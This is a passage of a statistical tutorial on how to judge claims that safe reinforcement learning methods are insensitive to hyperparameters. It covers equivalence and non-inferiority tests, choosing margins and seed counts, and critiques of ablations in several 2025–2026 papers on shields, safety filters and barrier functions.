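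With few seeds, an equivalence test can fail even when the two means are identical, because the margin must be larger than the standard error multiplied by the critical value. With three seeds per setting, the standard error is 0.82 standard deviations and the critical value is 2.13, so the margin must exceed about 1.74 standard deviations. In the CRAX seed study, the standard deviation was 7% of the mean in easy environments and 42% in hard ones, so the margin would have to exceed about 12% of the mean in an easy environment and 73% in a hard one.

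### Non-significance with adequate power

Some researchers try to strengthen a non-significant result by adding a power calculation. They argue that if the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the margin, and didn't find one, the effect must be smaller. Schuirmann calls this the power approach and shows that it can make a small effect easier to claim when the data are noisier.

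In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference isn't significant and the estimated power is above 80%, so the treatments count as equivalent under the power approach. If a more precise study found the same difference with a standard error of 2, the result would be significant and the treatments would no longer count as equivalent, even though this study provides much better evidence that the difference is below 20. The two one-sided tests sensibly reject the claim of equivalence for the noisy study and accept it for the precise one.

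Power calculations are still useful for planning an experiment. Once the results are in, the confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible.

### The region of practical equivalence

The Bayesian version replaces the margin with a region of practical equivalence, the range of effects too small to matter. The researcher starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each effect size was before the experiment. She combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution, then calculates how much of the posterior probability lies inside the region.

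In the example with 50 seeds, the probability that the effect is between −3 and 3 is about 98% under a flat prior, which favours no effect size over another. With ten seeds and the same observed difference, the probability is about 76%. A common decision rule requires the whole 95% posterior interval to lie inside the region. This rule is slightly stricter than the two one-sided tests, which use a 90% interval.

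A probability is easier to interpret than a test result, but with few seeds it depends heavily on the prior. Suppose three seeds per setting in a hard CRAX environment give identical means, and effects within ±10% count as negligible. A flat prior gives a 23% probability that the effect is within that range. A researcher who expected small effects might use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10%. That prior puts the probability at 68% before any training run, and the data raise it only to 70%. A paper that reports such a probability should also state the prior and the probability it gives without the data.

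### One-sided tests for cost

A claim that return is insensitive to a setting usually needs a test on each side of the margin, because "insensitive" means that the setting neither helps nor hurts much. For cost, only an increase is a problem, so the researcher just needs the test that rules out a large increase, called a non-inferiority test. She can compare the cost with the limit or with the base configuration.

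To compare it with the limit $d$, she calculates an upper 95% bound on the setting's average cost,

$$\bar C + t_{0.95}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

and checks that it is below $d$, or below $d$ plus a margin. In the Circle results of Spoor and colleagues, with a limit of 25 and ten seeds, the gradient update had an average cost of 19.9 and a standard deviation of 7.7. Its upper bound is 24.4, so it passes without a margin. The PID update averaged 23.4 with a standard deviation of 6.6. Its upper bound is 27.2, so its average is under the limit but the data don't show that its true cost is.

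If a method holds the true average cost exactly at the limit of 25, a test against that limit will pass only 5% of the time, however many seeds the researcher runs. She must either allow a margin above the limit or train with a stricter limit. With a margin of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 6.6, she would need about 43 seeds for an 80% chance of passing.

Comparing a setting with the base instead tests whether the change makes the agent less safe than it was. This takes about twice as many seeds per setting as a comparison with the limit, because the base's cost is also uncertain. It also doesn't test whether the base was safe. If the base has a true cost of 26 and the margin is 2.5, a setting with a cost of 28 counts as no worse, although it is 12% over the limit. If a later paper uses that setting as its base, the cost can rise further. Showing that a setting is safe therefore requires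 comparing its cost with the limit.

Both tests concern only the average cost, not the spread between runs, and passing means little where the limit doesn't bind.

### Choosing a margin

Schuirmann says the margin should be chosen by experts in medicine and pharmacy, "not by the statistician!" In reinforcement learning, the equivalent experts are the people who will use the trained agent. They can often translate return into something more concrete. In one Point Goal episode that Tomilin and colleagues illustrate, unconstrained PPO reaches 33 goals, and its average return in that environment is 36.6. One goal therefore corresponds to about 1.1 points of return, and a 10% margin allows a loss of about three goals per episode. Someone who needs the robot to make deliveries can judge whether that loss is acceptable.

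A margin can also come from the paper's own conclusions. In the main CRAX results, FOCOPS beats PPOLag on Point Goal by 2.9 points, about 8% of its return. A hyperparameter effect of 10% could reverse that ranking, so a paper that relies on the ranking needs a smaller margin.

Where neither source is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to study. With three seeds per setting, the margin for 80% power would be at least 17% in an easy CRAX environment and 100% in a hard one. Lakens accepts that small studies will get very wide margins, because the width makes it obvious how little they can rule out. But calling a method insensitive because its return probably didn't double would mislead most readers.

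The units of the margin also matter. Half a standard deviation would be 3.5% of the mean in the easy environments and 21% in the hard ones, so the noisiest environments would get the widest margins. Lakens recommends raw units when this is undesirable. A percentage of the base mean is often a reasonable compromise, although that mean is itself an estimate. For FOCOPS on Point Push, 10% is 5.3 points if the base mean comes from the sweep and 6.4 if it comes from the ten-seed results.

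Calling a method "insensitive" implies some threshold, and readers have to guess it if a paper doesn't state its margin. There is often no good reason to choose a margin of 10% rather than 8% or 15%, and Lakens also notes that one researcher's margin doesn't make smaller effects unimportant to everyone. Publishing the interval largely solves both problems, because readers can then apply their own margins.

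The interval is useful even if nobody set a margin beforehand. If it runs from −4% to 7%, researchers can say that the data rule out effects larger than 7%. They shouldn't then use 7% as the margin and claim that the method passed an equivalence test, because every experiment passes when the margin comes from its own interval. To claim that the remaining effects don't matter, they need to have fixed the margin in advance.

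### Seeds needed to show equivalence

If the true difference is zero, the number of seeds per setting for 80% power is approximately

$$n \approx 2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2 \approx 17\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% tests. Both tests have to pass, so the 1.282 allows each to fail 10% of the time, for a total failure chance of 20%. The result is close to the $16(s/\delta)^2$ needed to detect a difference of the same size, so showing that an effect is below 10% takes about as large a sample as detecting an effect of 10%.

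However, the formula assumes that the setting has no effect. If the true effect is half the margin, the estimate has half as much room before it crosses the nearer end, and the 17 becomes about 49. The required number also rises if the claim covers several environments. When each of three environments has an 80% chance of passing, all three pass only 51% of the time. Raising the chance that all pass to 80% increases the 17 to about 24 for three environments and about 30 for eight.

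For a margin of 10%, these are the approximate numbers of seeds per setting:

| Situation | Easy environment (s = 7%) | Hard environment (s = 42%) |
|---|---|---|
| No true effect, one environment | 9 | 300 |
| True effect of 5%, one environment | 25 | 870 |
| No true effect, claim for three environments | 12 | 420 |

Requiring every environment and every value of the hyperparameter to pass makes false claims less likely, so the tests don't need a correction for multiple comparisons. But the researcher should compare every pair of values. If she compares each value only with the base, the lowest could be almost 10% worse than the base and the highest almost 10% better, a difference of nearly 20% between them.

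### FOCOPS's multiplier learning rate

The flattest row in the second CRAX sweep is the learning rate of the multiplier in FOCOPS, which controls how quickly the penalty for cost responds to violations. The three values cover a tenfold range. Each entry gives the mean return, then the mean cost, over three seeds:

| Learning rate | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 55.5 / 24.2 | 123.2 / 24.1 |
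| 1 (base) | 37.2 / 25.0 | 52.8 / 25.4 | 120.7 / 24.1 |
| 3 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 53.2 / 24.8 | 131.0 / 24.1 |

The largest observed differences in return are 0.1, 2.7 and 10.3 points, or 0.3%, 5% and 9% of the base. The true differences could be larger, by an amount that depends on the noise.

The seed study gives one estimate of the noise, but FOCOPS may be steadier than the average method. The returns of FOCOPS under its other settings give a more specific estimate. The first sweep has nine FOCOPS configurations, one of which stands out in each environment because of its entropy coefficient. The other eight have returns between 43.2 and 53.5 on Point Push, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Each return is a mean of three runs, so the standard deviation of single runs would be about 5 points. The same calculation gives about 0.9 points on Point Goal and 12 on Reacher Reach.

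Adding the largest observed difference to the half-width of a 90% interval gives the largest effect that each noise estimate leaves plausible:

| Environment | Seed-study noise | Noise from FOCOPS's other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 12% | 4% |
| Point Push | 78% | 22% |
| Reacher Reach | 38% to 82% | 26% |

(The range for Reacher Reach runs from the average noise to the hard-environment noise.)

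The Point Goal results support a fairly strong claim that the method is insensitive to the learning rate. Effects above 12% are unlikely under either noise estimate, and the more specific estimate rules out effects above about 4%. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, neither estimate supports a margin of 10% or even 20%. The claim that the learning rate changes the return by less than 30% in those two environments depends on accepting the lower noise estimates.

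Those lower estimates may be unreliable. The eight configurations trained for 300 million steps rather than 500 million. If the sweeps also reused the seeds whose results agreed misleadingly well in the seed study, every FOCOPS cell on Point Push and Reacher Reach could be missing the same occasional failures. On Point Push, the unchanged base returned 52.8 in the sweep and 64.3 with ten seeds, a gap about four times the largest difference between the three learning rates.

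The missing data are the returns and costs of the 27 individual runs, with their seed numbers. They would show whether any run failed and how much the spread differs between settings. If the same seeds appear under every setting, a researcher could also subtract the returns seed by seed to remove any seed effects that the settings share. This doesn't always help, because with only three pairs the critical value rises from 2.13 to 2.92. Testing a 10% margin separately on Point Push and on Reacher Reach would take about 20 seeds per setting if the low noise estimates are right, and about 300 if the noise is 42%.

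The costs are all within 1 point of the limit, as expected with an adaptive multiplier. The learning rate would be more likely to affect violations during training, which the table doesn't cover.

### Two kinds of exploration noise

A much larger experiment comes closer to supporting a claim of no difference. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an algorithm for continuous actions. Its policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so it explores by adding random noise to its actions. The original version used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which successive values are similar, which pushes the agent in one direction for a while. Later researchers switched to Gaussian noise, which is independent at each step, and said that the change made no difference, but they published no evidence for this.

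*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* tests this in the DeepMind Control suite, which has 28 simulated control environments. For each kind of noise, the researchers used the benchmark's procedure to select one of 36 settings, with three runs per environment. The procedure selected the same setting for both kinds of noise. The researchers then ran that setting 30 more times in every environment with each kind of noise, for 840 runs per kind.

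The researchers saw "no meaningful difference in performance" between the average scores, even at the extremes of the 95% confidence intervals. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better in 10 of the 28 environments. If each kind of noise were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The researchers concluded that their results put the debate "to bed".

This is good evidence about the average because the final comparison uses new runs, a wide range of environments and many seeds. But the researchers did not set a margin for a "meaningful" difference beforehand, so readers have to decide whether the differences within the interval are small enough.

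The evidence is much weaker for individual environments. Suppose the standard deviation of single runs on the normalised scale is $s$ in every environment. With 30 runs of each kind, a test in one environment has 80% power to show equivalence only if the margin is at least $0.76s$. Averaging over 28 environments reduces this margin to about $0.14s$, so the average can rule out effects about one-fifth as large.

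Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did much better in one environment, WalkerRun, where a two-legged robot learns to run. This could be a chance result, since 28 tests at the 5% level should produce one or two false positives. Running new seeds would test that. It could also be a real effect of the noise. The researchers suggest a third possibility, that the shared setting sacrificed performance on WalkerRun to do well elsewhere. Tuning separately for WalkerRun would show whether the difference remains.

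The sweep also covered only weak noise, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1, because larger values rarely worked well. The final runs used 0.1. At such low levels, the kind of noise may matter less than it would in a task that requires more exploration. The result supports a claim about average performance in this suite, with weak noise and one shared setting, but it doesn't show that the kind of noise is irrelevant for every task.

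### Five statements and the evidence for each

Instead of just calling a method "insensitive", an author can usually say which effects the experiment rules out. Each statement below gives the range of values, the environments, the number of seeds and the training budget, because the result may not hold if these change. All of the examples use a cost limit of 25.

1. Not resolved. The interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter. This needs no further evidence, and it is the right description of many three-seed rows. For example: "On Point Push, three seeds per setting and 500 million steps do not establish whether changing PPOPID's proportional gain between 1 and 30 affects return."

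2. No large effect. The interval rules out effects above a stated size, but that size may still matter to some users. The authors need an estimate of the noise and should say where it came from. For example: "On Point Goal, changing FOCOPS's multiplier learning rate between 0.3 and 3 is unlikely to change return by more than 12% (three seeds per setting, 500 million steps, noise taken from a separate 20-seed study)."

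3. Equivalent within a margin on average. The authors fix the margin and the normalisation in advance, and the 90% interval for the average effect of each pair of values lies inside the margin. They also print the effect in each environment, since opposite effects can cancel. With invented results, the sentence could be: "Averaged over Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, changing the learning rate between 0.3 and 3 changed return by less than our preset margin of 10% (widest 90% interval −4% to 5%, 100 seeds per setting in each environment, 500 million steps). Effects in single environments may be larger."

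4. Equivalent in every environment. Every pair of values passes the equivalence test for return in every environment, and every value passes a one-sided test for cost. This is the closest an ablation can come to showing that a method is insensitive. Again with invented results: "In each of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, any two of the learning rates 0.3, 1 and 3 differed in return by less than 10%, and average cost stayed below 27.5 (12 seeds per setting on Point Goal and 420 on the others, 500 million steps, both margins set in advance)."

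5. Dependent on the environment. A direct comparison shows that the effects differ, and a claim that the sign reverses also needs convincing evidence for each sign. For example: "Raising FOCOPS's entropy coefficient from 0 to 0.02 increased return on Reacher Reach and reduced it on Point Goal (three seeds per setting, 300 million steps, noise on Point Goal estimated from repeats of the base configuration)."

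## Reading published ablations of safe control methods

Few authors make statements as specific as these. Most ablations take up a page or less in a paper about a new method, and the authors often just want to show that the default settings aren't fragile. That requires less evidence than a claim of insensitivity, and many groups can't run more seeds. In the following examples from 2025 and 2026, some conclusions are well supported, and most of the others need only a change of wording.

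### Eight tasks with no consistent pattern

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shield for robots whose friction, mass and other physical properties change between episodes. When the robot is close to danger, the shield samples several candidate actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and rules out the unsafe ones. Sampling more candidates should help, because it makes the shield more likely to find a safe one.

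They varied the number of candidates in eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds and 2 million training steps. These are the mean cost rates, or percentages of time steps with a violation:

| Task | 5 candidates | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 2.27 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| Point Button | 2.43 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Point Push | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Point Circle | 1.38 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
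| Car Goal | 2.12 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.65 |
| Car Button | 1.86 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.52 |
| Car Push | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Car Circle | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 1.49 |

Kwon and colleagues write that the number of candidates "influences performance" but shows "no consistent pattern due to randomness in the sampling procedure". The pattern is indeed inconsistent, since going from 5 to 50 candidates raises the cost rate in five tasks and lowers it in three.

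The table doesn't show that the number of candidates has any influence, though. Analysis of variance can test this by dividing the variance of the four means in a task by the variance that seed noise alone would give them. With four settings and three seeds, this ratio averages 1.33 when the setting has no effect, which is above 1 because the noise estimate is uncertain. Across the returns and cost rates of all eight tasks, the sixteen ratios average 1.36. This assumes that the published ± values are standard deviations, but the tables don't specify what they are. If they are standard errors, the ratios are only a third as large.

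Ordinary seed noise is therefore enough to explain the table. The explanation based on random sampling could still be right, but it needs its own test, such as repeating the sweep with a more accurate predictor to see whether a pattern appears.

The number of candidates could also have a large effect that three seeds are too few to detect. The 95% interval for a change in cost rate extends about 30% of the average in either direction in Car Button, the most precise case, and 113% in Car Circle. A cautious summary would be, "With three seeds per setting, we found no consistent effect of varying the number of candidates from 5 to 50, but we cannot rule out changes of 30% or more in the cost rate."

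The same paper varies a safety bonus from 0.05 to 1 and reports that the bonus "frequently improves either reward or cost". This claim is weak because half of all comparisons would improve exactly one outcome if the bonus did nothing and the two outcomes were independent. An agent that only moves along the frontier between return and cost also improves one and worsens the other. With the Point robot, 13 of the 16 comparisons with the base algorithm improve exactly one outcome, and three improve both.

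The evidence is better when the base algorithm is the Lagrangian version of PPO. In Point Circle, the cost rate is 13.38 ± 6.74 without the bonus and 2.15 ± 1.27 with the largest bonus. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.1 because the three baseline runs differ so much. But three numbers with a mean of 13.38 and a standard deviation of 6.74 can't include one below 5.6. Likewise, no run with a bonus of 0.1 or more can have exceeded 4.8. All three baseline runs were therefore worse than all nine of those runs, which has a 1 in 220 probability of happening by chance. The bonus may not be the only cause of the difference, since the baseline received the true physical parameters, which the new method normally has to infer.

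Kwon and colleagues also see "a clear pattern" of larger bonuses being safer for the Point robot. Raising the bonus from 0.05 to 1 lowers the cost rate in all four Point tasks but raises it in three of the four Car tasks. They could have written: "In Point Circle, agents with a bonus of at least 0.1 had a much lower cost rate than the baseline. The best size of bonus remains unclear."

### A penalty that must be large enough

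In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) give an example of a clear trend. They trained a neural network to act as a safety filter that changes the policy's action as little as possible. During training, a penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much predicted harm counts relative to the size of the correction. The ablation varies the maximum value of $\lambda$, with three seeds in two environments. In the double integrator, the agent accelerates a point along a line, and the reward is highest outside the permitted zone. In Car Circle, a car earns reward by driving in a circle within boundaries.

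| Maximum penalty | Double integrator, safe episodes | Double integrator, return | Car Circle, safe episodes | Car Circle, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.01% | −208.2 | 95.31 ± 5.63% | 19.0 |
| Half | 99.99% | −220.5 | 99.48 ± 0.90% | 18.5 |
| Default | 100% | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Double | 100% | −221.4 | 100% | 17.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety requires a sufficiently large penalty. This is clear without a statistical test in the double integrator, where a quarter of the default penalty makes almost every episode unsafe. That setting also gives the highest return, so a table of returns alone would have made it look best.

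A simplified version of the filter shows why the change can be so abrupt. Suppose the proposed action lies a distance $g$ beyond the safe boundary, and predicted harm rises by $c$ for each unit of distance. The filter chooses the correction $u$ that minimises

$$u^2 + \lambda c\,(g-u)_+.$$

Below the boundary correction $g$, the derivative is $2u - \lambda c$, so the best choice is

$$u = \min\Big(g,\ \frac{\lambda c}{2}\Big).$$

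The largest correction is proportional to the penalty. If the default allows corrections of up to 3 units and the task regularly needs 1, half the penalty still allows 1.5, but a quarter allows only 0.75, so the filter falls short whenever the task needs 1. Once the penalty is large enough to allow the needed correction, raising it further makes no difference in this simplified model. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar levelling off in velocity tasks with two simulated robots, where raising its $\alpha$ setting above 0.5 brought little further improvement in constraint satisfaction.

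The evidence from Car Circle is weaker. With a quarter of the penalty, the average safety rate is only 1.4 standard errors below 100%. The result agrees with the mechanism and with the other environment, but it wouldn't be convincing alone.

Zhang and colleagues also call the results "robust to moderate changes", based on the runs with half the penalty. In Car Circle, those runs have a mean of 99.48% and a standard deviation of 0.90, which imply two perfect runs and one at about 98.4%, because no run can exceed 100%. One run in three had violations, compared with none in three at the default, but three runs are too few to tell whether halving the penalty matters. The evaluation also uses the safest of three late checkpoints, which could hide some failures, although that checkpoint is chosen on a separate validation set.

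In the ablation, reducing the maximum penalty to a quarter made the filter fail almost completely in the double integrator. With half the penalty, at least 99% of episodes were safe on average in both environments, but one of the three Car Circle runs had violations.

### A small drop that doubles the failures

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, trained a neural network to act as a control barrier function, using only recorded data. They tested its robustness to network size on a simulated vehicle that has to avoid one obstacle. These are the percentages of safe episodes, with 500 episodes and five seeds:

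| Hidden layers | 256 neurons per layer | 96 | 64 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.28 ± 0.54 | 97.18 ± 0.41 | 96.96 ± 1.21 | – |
| 3 | 98.04 ± 0.30 | 97.36 ± 0.22 | 97.12 ± 0.23 | 96.54 ± 1.62 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 96.82 ± 1.24 |

Safety falls at every step from wider to narrower networks, with both two and three layers, although Tayal and colleagues say that size doesn't affect safety significantly "until we drop the size by too much". If width had no effect, there would be a 1 in 144 chance of seeing that order at both depths. The first step alone, from 256 to 96 neurons with two layers, lowers safety by 1.1 points, which is 3.6 standard errors.

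The effect looks small or large depending on how it is expressed. From the largest value in the table to the smallest, the share of safe episodes falls by only 1.7 points, but the share of unsafe episodes roughly doubles, from 1.7% to 3.5%. The best competing method reached 95.78% safe episodes, so the new method also loses about 70% of its lead with the smaller network.

It isn't clear what the five seeds represent. If one trained network had a true safety rate of 98.28%, its measured rate would vary between batches of 500 episodes with a standard deviation of 0.58 points. The published standard deviation for that cell is 0.54, so the seeds may be repeated tests of a single network rather than separate training runs.

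A bigger limitation is that the sweep covers only one environment. Tayal and colleagues chose the vehicle because its results are easy to visualise, which is reasonable. But they suggest from their additional experiments that the method "generalises reliably beyond the specific tasks considered". A network large enough for a vehicle with three state variables could be too small for their four-legged robot with eight control inputs. They could more safely write, "In the vehicle task, reducing the network from two layers of 256 neurons to three layers of 48 lowered the safety rate from 98.3% to 96.5%. We did not vary network size elsewhere."

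Another of their settings, the expectile, has results in more environments. It determines how strongly training favours the best outcomes in the data over typical ones. In the vehicle task, the safety rate rises steadily from 96.53% to 98.28% as the expectile goes from 0.5 to 0.99. In three other simulated robots, raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the return and increases the cost:

| Robot | Return at 0.9 | Return at 0.99 | Cost at 0.9 | Cost at 0.99 |
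|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 792 | 735 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Half-Cheetah | 680 | 583 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 770 | 527 | 0 | 0.27 |

Tayal and colleagues plausibly explain that the vehicle moves predictably, so the controller can repeat the best recorded outcome. In noisier data, the best outcome may have been luck. They present the second experiment as a test of this reasoning, which makes the result more credible.

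The reversal is uncertain because the results for the three robots have no error bars, and the vehicle's improvement between 0.9 and 0.99 is only 0.56 points, or 1.2 standard errors. The description of the base configuration is also inconsistent. Tayal and colleagues say their main experiments use 0.9, but the main vehicle result is 98.28 ± 0.54, identical to the 0.99 cell.

### Stable settings and a curve that isn't monotonic

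*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. Every three minutes, the controller predicts the risk of each possible dose and discards the doses whose risk is above a threshold. An ensemble of neural networks then estimates the value of the remaining doses, and the controller picks the best. If every dose is too risky, it picks the least risky one.

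The ablation varies the length of patient history the controller uses, the risk threshold and the number of networks in the ensemble, with three seeds per setting. Liu and colleagues describe the results as stable across nearby history lengths and ensemble sizes, and say that the threshold has "the expected safety-performance effect". A higher threshold allows riskier doses, and raising it increased the time patients spent with low blood sugar.

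The number of networks may have looked unimportant partly because the controller often didn't use them. Over the last 48 hours of an evaluation, predicted risk was above the threshold in 47.6% of steps. If this refers to the doses the controller chose, every available dose was above the threshold at those steps, and the ensemble didn't affect the choice. This is like sweeping a multiplier's step size where the cost limit doesn't bind. A less risky patient or a higher threshold might give a different result.

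An average over patients can also hide effects on individuals. In the main results, ten simulated adults spent an average of 4.2% of the time with low blood sugar, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points between patients. A few patients must account for most of the total, so a setting could seriously harm one of them without changing the average much.

In a separate sweep, Liu and colleagues raised a penalty on predicted risk from 0 to 1 and found that it affected reward and cost, "but not monotonically". They explain that the penalty only influences learning, while the threshold still determines which actions are allowed. That may be true, but noise would also produce an uneven curve. If the penalty had no effect, the results for five settings would be in perfect order, rising or falling, in only one sweep in 60. Even if each step truly lowered the cost by one standard error of the difference,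 all five would be in the right order at most half the time.

The noise could easily be that large. In the main results for one navigation task, the method's cost was 106 ± 51. If the ±51 is the spread between training runs, the 95% interval for a difference between two settings with three seeds each is about ±116. A cautious summary would be that nearby history lengths and ensemble sizes gave similar average results in the glucose simulator, but three seeds are too few to determine the shape of the penalty's effect.

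### Sensitivity as a standard deviation

Some authors put a number on sensitivity. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, trained simulated vehicles to cross an intersection, using a control barrier function to calculate a safety reward. They compared this with rewards based on distance or time to collision. They define sensitivity as the standard deviation of total reward across all the settings they tried:

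| Safety reward | Mean | Standard deviation | Best | Best minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

The standard deviation is easy to calculate, but it should appear with the mean, because a method that failed equally badly at every setting would have a standard deviation of zero. The last column, calculated from the published results, may be more useful because it shows how much reward someone would lose on average by picking a tested setting at random. The barrier function also does better on this measure.

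The comparison isn't quite even, because the barrier reward has one threshold and each baseline has two. If a baseline's two thresholds contributed equally and independently to the variance, each alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.3 for the distance baseline or 2.6 for the time-to-collision baseline. Both are still more than twice the barrier reward's 1.1.

The choice of which range to test matters more. Both baselines did best with a road-distance threshold of 0.003 metres, the smallest value tested. (The vehicles are models with a 16-centimetre wheelbase.) Larger thresholds may explain much of the baselines' poor performance, and therefore much of their apparent sensitivity. Xu and Alrifaee could check this without new training by fixing that threshold at 0.003 metres and recalculating the standard deviation over the other one.

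The number of training runs behind each setting is not reported. However, noise contributes to the barrier method's standard deviation of 1.1, so the noise is probably not much larger than that. If the baselines are similarly noisy, noise alone doesn't explain their much larger spread.

The difference between the best settings is less certain. The paper reports a 10.4% improvement because the barrier reward's best result is 8.5, against 7.7 for time to collision. But if all nine barrier settings were equivalent, with a mean of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the highest would be about 8.8 by chance. The evidence supports a sentence close to the original: "In one intersection, and over the ranges tested, total reward varied less with the barrier function's threshold than with the thresholds of either baseline."

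### Two apparent reversals in one table

The last example doesn't involve safety constraints, but its authors are unusually careful about what their seeds can show. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, studied an algorithm that trains several networks to predict future reward. Each network can learn from its own predictions or from the lowest prediction in the ensemble, and a ratio between 0 and 1 sets how much weight its own predictions get. They tested five ratios on two simulated robots, with five seeds:

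| Ratio | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,045 ± 3,087 | 4,199 ± 4,128 |
| 0.25 | 8,929 ± 6,971 | 8,170 ± 1,977 |
| 0.5 | 5,375 ± 6,876 | 12,311 ± 3,250 |
| 0.75 | 4,564 ± 9,154 | 13,157 ± 2,978 |
| 1 | −11 ± 8 | 16,609 ± 5,711 |

This reversal is convincing. Return falls at every step on Ant and rises at every step on HalfCheetah. The change across the full range is about 9 standard errors on Ant and 3.5 on HalfCheetah, both well above the 1.64 that a test for a reversal requires with two environments. Allowing for the small number of seeds, the p-value is about 0.005, or 0.02 after correcting for the five hyperparameters in the study.

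The cause is less certain because the sweeps used different base settings for the two robots, which might explain part of the reversal. A reader summarizing the result could accurately write, "Raising the ratio from 0 to 1 reduced return on Ant and increased it on HalfCheetah, with the other settings chosen separately for each robot."

The same table contains another apparent reversal. A coefficient controls how strongly the policy avoids actions on which the networks disagree. Changing it from −0.5 to 0 removes this avoidance. The return rises from 5,059 to 11,607 on Ant and falls from 18,121 to 15,429 on HalfCheetah, but each change is only about 0.9 standard errors.

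The Ant results are so noisy because most runs fail. For the four negative coefficients, the standard deviation is almost exactly twice the mean. One successful run and four near zero would produce this ratio if the standard deviation was calculated with a divisor of 5 rather than 4. (The standard errors above allow for this.) The figures for a coefficient of 0 would fit about three successes in five runs. If the coefficient had no effect on the success rate, a difference at least as large as one success versus three would still occur about half the time.

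Zhang, Zheng and Zhang report that some Ant settings produced returns above 20,000 with some seeds and near zero with others. They correctly conclude that the table does not document "a statistically resolved ordering of LCB coefficients". LCB stands for lower confidence bound, the cautious estimate that the coefficient adjusts.

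## Choosing further runs when the ablation settles nothing

A researcher can publish an unresolved ablation as it stands and say that it is unresolved. If she has computing time left, adding a few seeds to every cell is usually a poor use of it. The best runs to add depend on whether she wants to estimate a setting's average effect, estimate its effect in one environment, or check whether one suspicious reversal is real.

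### More seeds or more environments

Suppose she wants the average effect over a whole family of environments, of which she has tested $k$. Seed noise makes this average uncertain, and so does $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true effect between environments. With $n$ seeds per setting, its variance is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + 2s^2/n}{k},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of single runs. More seeds shrink only the second term, while more environments shrink both. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $s = 0.42$, as shares of the mean return, the standard errors are:

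| Environments | Seeds per setting | Training runs for two settings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 3 | 36 | 0.16 |
| 18 | 1 | 36 | 0.15 |
| 3 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.12 |

With three environments, no number of seeds brings the standard error below 0.12. Twelve environments with three seeds each get there in 72 runs.

For a fixed number of runs, it is always better under the formula to use more environments, even with one seed in each. But a new environment takes work to set up, and a single seed gives no estimate of the noise. If setting up an environment takes as much work as $c$ training runs, the best number of seeds per environment is about $(s/\tau)\sqrt{c}$. With $s/\tau = 2$, this gives four seeds when set-up takes as much work as four runs, and about ten when it takes as much as 25.

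CRAX has eight environments ready to use, and its sweeps cover three. At the easiest level the cost limit binds in six of the eight, so a sweep of a safety setting could cover six environments without extra set-up. In Humanoid Height, the limit also binds from the second level up, where unconstrained PPO has a cost of 52.1. The researcher should choose the environments before seeing any results. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* warns that picking a subset afterwards biases the sample towards environments with higher performance.

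If she only cares about the environments she has already tested, $\tau$ drops out of the formula and new seeds are the right purchase.

### One suspected reversal

A suspected reversal involves two settings in two environments, so all the new seeds belong in those four cells. For P3O's growth factor, the cells are 1.05 and 1.3, each run on both Point Push and Reacher Reach. If the true effects are as large as they looked in the sweep and single runs have a standard deviation of 42%, about eight seeds per cell give an 80% chance of confirming the sign of the effect in both environments.

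However, the largest effects in a table are probably exaggerated. If the true effects are half as large as reported, confirming them takes about 32 seeds per cell, or 128 runs for four cells. Spreading those runs over all 69 cells of the sweep would add fewer than two seeds to each and settle very little.

The researcher should judge the reversal on the new runs alone, because the old ones suggested it in the first place. Adding three old seeds to 32 new ones would narrow the intervals by only about 4%. The new runs also need new seed numbers. If the sweep used seeds 0 to 2 and the confirmation starts again from 0, its first three runs may just reproduce the old ones.

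### The base configuration and the values to try

When the goal is to compare several alternatives with the base configuration, extra runs of the base are efficient because every comparison uses them. In the first CRAX sweep, ten alternative PPOPID settings share one base. Raising that base from three seeds to ten takes seven more runs per environment and reduces the standard error of all ten comparisons by 19%. Adding seeds evenly to all 11 configurations would take about 18 runs per environment for the same reduction.

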